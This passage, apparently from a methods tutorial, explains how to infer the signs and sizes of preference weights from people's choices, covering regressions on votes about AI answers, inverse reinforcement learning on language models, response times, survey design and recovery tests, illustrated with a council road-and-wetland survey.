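Fitting features together can also turn a positive weight negative. The table gives weights as changes in log odds per standard deviation. All the fits include model strengths, and the last column includes every feature the researchers measured:

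| Votes analysed by | Feature | Fitted alone | Fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Figures | +0.41 | +0.52 |
| | Words | +0.25 | −0.21 |
| | Pages | +0.27 | −0.31 |
| Zilinskas and colleagues | Bold text | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| | Lists | +0.16 | +0.02 |

One explanation for the change in sign is that people like figures and tolerate the pages that come with them. If each figure is worth +1, each page is worth −0.3 and each figure comes with two pages, then a regression on pages alone attributes half of a figure's value to each page. The estimated weight per page is then 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2.

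But the joint fit doesn't establish that people dislike words or pages. Its 95% interval for words runs from −0.65 to +0.23, nearly three times as wide as when words are fitted alone. Long analyses tend to have more of every feature, so few comparisons separate words from the rest.

Adding the related feature to the regression doesn't always solve the problem. Zilinskas and colleagues' regression on the Compar:IA votes included answer length and two measures of vocabulary variety. The first, the number of different words in an answer divided by its total number of words, had a weight of −0.31, as if people disliked a varied vocabulary. This ratio falls as an answer gets longer, because long texts repeat common words. The second measured variety within short stretches of text, which largely removes the effect of length, and its weight was +0.16.

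An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. The first measure may have picked up this difference, which a single weight on length can't represent.

With smaller sets of votes, the sign of a weight can change from one set to the next. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected two rounds of votes for *RSI Arena* on ten language models that AI agents had trained. Their joint fit gave bold text a weight of +0.223 in the first round, with an interval that barely excluded zero, and −0.007 in the second. The gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner, but the interval for the length weight included zero once the fit accounted for formatting and model strength.

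### What people say they value

Inferring weights from choices would be unnecessary if people could simply report them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the public data set PRISM to compare the qualities people say they value with those they reward. The 1,396 participants first rated how important various qualities of AI answers were to them, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then held a median of six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same question, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

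The researchers fitted 29,347 ratings with twelve features of the text. They designed seven of these to match qualities in the survey and five to measure things it had not asked about. The regression compared only answers to the same question from the same person, and controlled for the model and the answer's position on the screen. These are some of the weights, in rating points per standard deviation:

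| Feature | In the survey? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the question | Yes | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Phrases expressing caution | Yes | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight, although the survey never mentioned it. The answers came from late-2023 models and had a median length of only 57 words, so the weight may be smaller for today's longer answers. The regression that gave refusals a negative weight also included length, so that weight does not just reflect a dislike of short answers.

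The model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. Most of the variation therefore came from something else, such as whether the answer was correct, or from chance.

People's stated priorities were only weakly related to their weights on the matching text features. When someone rated a quality one standard deviation more important, the weight on its text feature was only 0.09 points higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason may be that the text features were poor measures of the qualities. For "factual and informative", the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words, but these counts had almost no connection with how factual people found an answer. Length had a clearer connection, so people who want facts may reward long answers because they seem more informative.

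When Chen and colleagues instead measured each quality by how other participants perceived the model that wrote the answer, the difference rose from 0.09 to 0.93 points. So stated priorities contain information about what people reward, but not about features like length.

Specific requests were more informative about length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. For someone who had asked for them in all of their other conversations, the estimate implies a weight of roughly zero.

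People's weights on length also varied, with an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation between people of 0.17, on a scale that adjusts for how widely each person's ratings vary. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people have a negative weight and prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. But six conversations are too few to identify these people, because weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations were almost uncorrelated. When predicting new ratings, the most useful personal information raised the share of pairs ranked correctly by only 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%.

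### Replacing the raters with a model

Language models, which developers also use as judges, can weigh the same features differently than people do. Sun and colleagues had three language models judge 500 of the pairs that people had voted on. People chose the analysis with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the models. In 37 pairs, the models agreed that one analysis was more correct and the other had better figures. People chose the more correct one in 40.5% of these pairs, and the models did so in 68% to 78%. Weights fitted to the models' choices would therefore be a poor guide to the users' preferences.

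A language model trained on people's votes may change in ways the voters never asked for. In the second stage of RSI Arena, each AI agent received the votes on the model it had trained and then trained that model further. The median answer from one of these models grew from 61 to 508 tokens (words or pieces of words). A regression on the votes can show that people rewarded length, but it can't show what the model learned from the votes.

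### Recovering a language model's reward

An analyst can study what a language model has learned by treating the model itself as the chooser. The model writes an answer one token at a time, so the analyst can use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to look for a reward function that explains this sequence of choices.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this with a known true reward. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to provide the reward. They used a margin method to find a reward function that scored non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original one. The recovered rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, although the abstract's figure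 is "up to 85%".

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had sorted the examples by toxicity before fitting. A method that learned to recognise toxic text from those examples would also do well, whatever the language model had learned. Still, accuracy fell to 50% when the smaller model's original training had gone badly, so the result depends partly on the model's behaviour. Training with the recovered reward reduced the smaller model's probability of writing toxic text from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% after training with the true reward. Neither reward made much difference for the larger model.

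The recovered reward was not unique. Sixty rounds of fitting produced 60 reward functions for the smaller model. Eight of them classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The average reward for toxic sentences was positive under the function recovered from the smaller model and strongly negative under the one from the larger model. The fit uses only differences between rewards, so zero is arbitrary here too.

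Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. That makes sense for training a new model, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know which reward shaped an existing one.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to narrow the set of possible reward functions by giving extra weight to pairs of texts that the fitted reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. They proved that these stricter requirements make the set smaller. They also measured how far each recovered reward was from the true one, ignoring differences of scale and zero point. On this measure, 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the exact opposite.

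The paper's best classifier had an F1 score, a measure of classification on which 1 is perfect, of 0.80, compared with 0.75 and 0.76 for two standard methods. But it was farther from the true reward, at a distance of 0.82 compared with 0.69 and 0.71. The paper's text describes this version as the closest to the true reward, which contradicts its table. A different version, which used toxicity labels to find the misclassified examples, came closer than the standard methods, at 0.63, but classified no better than they did.

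Narrowing the set of possible rewards helps only if those that remain are closer to the truth. The method assumes that the trained model's text is always better than the original model's. Where that is false for a pair of texts, a correct reward function may look wrong, and giving that pair extra weight would make the reward function worse.

Neither study produced signed weights on named features such as length or refusal, because both fitted rewards to a network's internal representation of the text. A classifier supplied the true reward in both, so the recovered reward functions are not direct evidence of what human raters like or dislike.

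## Collecting choices that settle the signs and checking the result

In votes on AI answers, length, lists and detail tend to rise together, and the analyst has to separate them afterwards. An analyst who writes the questions can keep them apart from the start. For the landowners, the procedure could go like this:

1. List the weights whose signs are in doubt, such as those on a neighbour's gain, wetland damage and paperwork.
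2. For each one, write a question whose options differ only in that category. To test damage, offer two roads that each help one neighbour and take one day of paperwork, but damage one hectare and two hectares.
3. Let people decline both roads, since otherwise the answers can't show whether either is better than nothing.
4. Ask again in different surroundings, for example with a stranger in place of the neighbour, or with a road that goes ahead unless the landowner objects.
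5. Fit the weights, see which intervals still include zero, and spend the remaining questions on those.

The options should also differ enough for the preference to show in the answers. If the true weight on damage is −0.3 per hectare and β = 1, 57% of landowners prefer a road that damages one hectare less, which is hard to tell from an even split. If the difference is eight hectares, 92% do. Each answer to the eight-hectare question carries about 20 times as much information about the weight. With much larger differences, nearly everyone gives the same answer and the information per answer falls again. This calculation assumes that every hectare counts the same, so the analyst should include some smaller differences to check that assumption.

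### Choosing the next question

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how quickly well-chosen tasks can reveal what a person values. Suppose a person can stay in one place or move to a reference place worth zero. The analyst knows only that the first place's value to her is between −1 and +1. In each task, the analyst adds a known reward for staying and watches what she does. If the value is −0.3, she leaves when the added reward is 0, which settles the sign. She stays when the added reward is 0.5 and leaves when it is 0.25, so after three tasks the analyst knows that the value lies between −0.5 and −0.25. Each further task halves the range.

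This works only if she always takes the better option. At β = 1, someone who values staying at −0.3 stays 43% of the time, and a search that halves the range after each answer can't recover from a mistaken answer. With real people, the analyst should repeat each question before narrowing the range.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) applies a similar idea to a robot learning which side effects people mind. The method groups similar situations and asks more questions in the groups where recent answers differed most from the robot's predictions. It also chooses between feedback formats, such as approving an action or correcting it, based on what the robot has learned from each and how much effort each takes.

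One of their formats can misplace the zero point. The robot asks which of two actions is safer and labels the other unacceptable. If both are harmless, the person picks at random, and the robot penalizes a harmless action. Letting the person answer "both are fine" would prevent this.

### Which choices reveal most

A choice is good evidence of a preference if someone without that preference would probably have chosen differently. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested whether people reason this way. They gave 85 students cards showing 47 choices. Half of the students read that the choices were between bags of sweets, and the other half read that they were between sets of electric shocks. Every chosen option contained a particular item, X. The students ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for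 X or, for shocks, a tolerance of it.

For sweets, the strongest evidence was someone taking X alone when four other single sweets were available. The weakest was taking X when there was no other option, followed by choices in which every option contained X. Taking X and three other sweets instead of one different sweet also ranked low, since almost anyone would do that. With shocks, choosing a larger bundle is more revealing, because few people would accept two shocks instead of one unless they found both fairly easy to bear.

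Jern and colleagues also ranked the choices by applying Bayes' rule to the softmax rule. This ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. A ranking based only on how likely each choice would be if X were the person's favourite had a correlation of −0.51 for sweets. Under this ranking, taking the only option is excellent evidence because someone who loves X is certain to take it, even though everyone else is certain to take it too.

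However, the students knew in advance that people like sweets and dislike shocks. None of the 47 choices could have settled a sign, because none included the option of receiving nothing. Someone who takes shock X over four others may only find it the least bad. Jern and colleagues left out choices such as the one between X with A and A alone, because anyone who likes sweets would take both. That is one of the best questions to ask when an analyst doesn't know whether people like X, because the better option depends only on the sign of X's weight.

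Offering uncertain outcomes can also help the analyst estimate a weight more precisely. If helping the neighbour is worth +1, the landowner who allowed a harmless road but refused one that damaged a hectare could have any weight on damage below −1. The analyst can narrow this range by offering roads that might damage the hectare. If she allows roads with up to a 20% chance of damage, then 1 + 0.2 × w(damage) = 0, so the weight is −5.

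Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this. In their example, a doctor treats a patient if the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If the diagnosis were always certain, the doctor would treat exactly the patients with heart attacks whatever the value of c, so no number of decisions would reveal it. When diagnoses are uncertain, c can be estimated from the decisions, and a threshold of 20% means the doctor considers missing a heart attack four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, the paper's formula requires ten times as many decisions.

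This result gives the size of a trade-off but not its direction, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that a right decision is always better than a wrong one. They also assume that people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities. If the landowner treats a 20% chance as 30%, her weight on damage is −3.3 instead of −5.

### What response times add

People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this to estimate how strong a preference is. If buying a product counts as +1 and skipping it as −1, a standard psychological model of decisions implies that

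value of buying, relative to skipping ∝ average choice / average decision time

If all 100 visitors to an online shop reject two products, the first in one second on average and the second in two, the formula gives −1 for the first and −0.5 for the second, even though the choices are identical. Response times help most when preferences are strong and choices are one-sided, and add little when preferences are weak. They are therefore more useful for measuring a large weight than for finding the sign of a small one.

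*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses response times to check the signs of preference weights. Suppose a landowner allows 70% of harmless roads, so the softmax rule gives helping a positive weight. But allowing a road might be worth +1 to her on seven days out of ten and −3 on the other three. The average would then be −0.2, and the positive weight would be wrong. In that case she would refuse quickly, because she feels strongly on the days she refuses.

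If her refusals are slow enough, this can't be the explanation. Let p be the share of roads she allows. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that she values allowing at least as much as refusing, on average, if this holds at every time t:

share of refusals made by t ≤ p / (1 − p) × share of approvals made by t

Here p / (1 − p) is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. So if she makes 30% of her approvals within two seconds, she must make no more than 70% of her refusals in that time. The proof does not require the softmax rule, but it assumes that she picks whatever she values more at the moment and decides faster when the difference is larger. The proof doesn't help with someone who always acts against her own wishes.

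Response times also depend on how fast people read and how long the question is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as a method that used choices alone to perform equally well. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) presents an estimator in which small errors in the model of response times don't bias the weights.

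### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

When people compare clips of behaviour, they may judge the total reward in each clip or the regret, meaning how far the decisions fell short of the best ones. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to use whichever standard the analyst's model assumes. Participants learned how many points each outcome was worth in a delivery game, then compared pairs of short routes. The table shows whether each change moved their answers towards the intended standard:

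| Change | Towards total reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Show the total reward or regret of each route | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to work it out | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a different game | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | Slightly | Too little to rule out chance |

The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only 9 or 10 and could easily have missed small effects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Even without training, people's answers in the new game matched the regret model fairly closely.

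In the rewording experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The others asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. The researchers also tried rewording in a version of the game where tunnels led to random places. One question there asked which path people would prefer to start with. It was meant to make them consider where each route ended as well as the points earned along it, but it significantly moved answers towards regret instead.

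When people's answers agreed more closely with the model, the fitted reward function usually improved, but not always. People trained to judge by total reward did so, yet the reward functions fitted to their answers led to good driving less often than those fitted to untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this happened because judging by total reward leaves the reward function ambiguous.

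Such methods may shape preferences as well as measure them. The researchers wanted to change only how people express their preferences, and in these experiments the instructions fixed what each outcome was worth. A landowner, however, has her own values. If the council trains her to compare roads by people helped and hectares damaged, a model with two weights will fit her answers better, but possibly because she has stopped considering something else she cares about, such as strangers crossing her land.

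Rewording a question is easier to defend when each version is a fair question about something different. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that winning a lottery is better than losing it, even if buying the ticket was a poor decision. An analyst can ask about both outcomes and decisions, and fit the matching model to each set of answers. To check whether training has changed more than the landowners' answers, the council could train a random half of them and compare the two groups' later decisions about real roads.

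Less obvious features of a survey may matter too. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers have not thoroughly studied how subtle changes to an interface affect the way people use it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system.

### Testing the survey on simulated people

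Before paying for a survey, the analyst can run a *recovery test*. The analyst chooses some true weights, simulates answers with the softmax rule, and fits weights to those answers, then repeats this many times and counts how often a fitted weight has the wrong sign.

In the council's original survey, one group considered a harmless road and another considered a road that damaged one hectare. If the true weight on help is +1, the weight on damage comes out with the wrong sign this often, counting half of the exact ties as wrong:

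| True weight on damage | 100 answers per road | 400 answers per road |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Under 0.1% | Almost never |
| −0.3 | 17% | Under 3% |
| −0.1 | 38% | 26% |

A better question can help as much as a larger sample. If all 200 landowners choose directly between damaging one hectare and damaging two, a true weight of −0.3 is estimated as positive about 2% of the time, compared with 17% when the same number of people answer the original questions. Adding a "neither" option raises this to about 3%, a small increase given that the option also shows which roads people find acceptable.

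The analyst should also simulate people who don't fit the model. Suppose the simulated landowners put a value of +1.5 on leaving things as they are. A harmless road is then worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 to them compared with refusing, and an analyst who ignores this reluctance will estimate a negative weight on help. The estimated weight on damage is still about −0.3 on average, because the reluctance affects both roads equally. To get the sign on help right, the survey also needs a road that helps two people. A recovery test can reveal such design flaws, but it can't show whether real landowners behave like the simulated ones.

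### Predicting choices in a changed setting

A common check on fitted weights is to hold back some of the answers and see how well the weights predict them. This catches overfitting but often can't catch a wrong sign. For example, a thousand new walkers at site one would equally support all four of the weightings that fitted the earlier walkers there. But the weightings disagree about a new site where the two paths are equally long and only one crosses a flowerbed:

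| Weight per step | Weight on the flowerbed | Avoid it at the new site |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −3.2 | 96% |
| 0 | −2.2 | 90% |
| +1.1 | 0 | 50% |
| +2 | +1.8 | 14% |

Even twenty walkers at the new site would be enough to distinguish the first row from the last.

Laidlaw and Russell also warn that accurate predictions don't guarantee an accurate estimate of the doctor's trade-off. Suppose the doctor's true threshold is 20%, the analyst's estimate is 60%, and only 2% of patients fall between the two. The estimate predicts 98% of decisions correctly. But it implies that unnecessary treatment is 1.5 times as bad as a missed heart attack, while the doctor considers it only a quarter as bad.

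The best test is a new setting where the rival weightings disagree most, with the predictions written down in advance. If the predictions fail, the weights may be wrong, or people may see the new setting as a different kind of decision. Varying one thing at a time makes it easier to tell which.

### Finding what the model leaves out

An analyst with a very large data set can use a flexible model to find outcome categories that a simpler model lacks. Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths did this with 15.2 million Moral Machine answers in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. Their simple model had a weight for each character and penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It predicted 75.6% of held-back answers correctly. A neural network that could combine the same information in any way predicted 76.8% correctly.

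To find what the simple model was missing, Agrawal and colleagues compared its predictions with the network's rather than with people's answers, because the largest gaps between the model and the answers may be noise. In the most extreme case, 99.4% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, whereas only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans in 44 similar dilemmas. The network, whose predictions smooth out such oddities, predicted 17%.

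The largest gaps were in dilemmas where the car could stay on course and kill a human crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. In one, the simple model predicted that 70% of people would kill the human, but only 30% did. The model's penalties for swerving and crossing illegally added up to more than the difference between its weights for the human and the animal. The researchers added a feature for saving humans over animals, compared the models again and kept adding features. After four rounds, the simple model also reached 76.8%, and its weights were still easy to read.

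Overall accuracy improved by only 1.2 percentage points, but in the dilemmas with the largest gaps, the original model had predicted the opposite of what most people did. Overall accuracy alone would have given an analyst little reason to suspect this.

Some features found this way could be accidents of the data, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them in new experiments and registered their predictions in advance. In the first, people had to save either a human or a dog. They saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. In the second, people were more forgiving of children who crossed illegally alone than of those who crossed with an adult, although only three of the four predicted differences were significant. In the third, people chose between pedestrians at crossings without a signal. When the car was heading towards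 the kind of person they were less inclined to save, they treated that person almost like someone crossing illegally.

This method would not work for the council's survey because the network predicted worse than the simple model on small samples. It also can't separate outcomes that always occur together, since the network learns from the same choices.

### What to report

Suppose the council asks 200 landowners to choose between two roads or neither. Eighty-nine choose the road that damages one hectare, 66 choose the one that damages two, and 45 choose neither. A report of the weights should include the following:

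| Item | In this survey |
|---|---|
| Reference option | Neither road, which leaves the wetland as it is |
| Choice set | Two roads that each help one neighbour and damage one or two hectares, or neither |
| β | Set to 1, assuming that landowners tend to choose what they value more |
| Weight on damage | −0.30 per hectare, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to +0.02 |
| Weightings that fit equally well | The weight on help is +0.98 plus whatever value landowners put on refusing as such, which is unknown. The weight on damage is −0.30 in every case. |

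The interval for the weight on damage includes zero, so the report should say that the weight's sign is still uncertain. If 400 landowners answered in the same proportions, the interval would run from −0.52 to −0.07. A larger sample would not settle the sign of the weight on help, because both roads help exactly one neighbour. To settle it, the council would have to offer a road that helps two.
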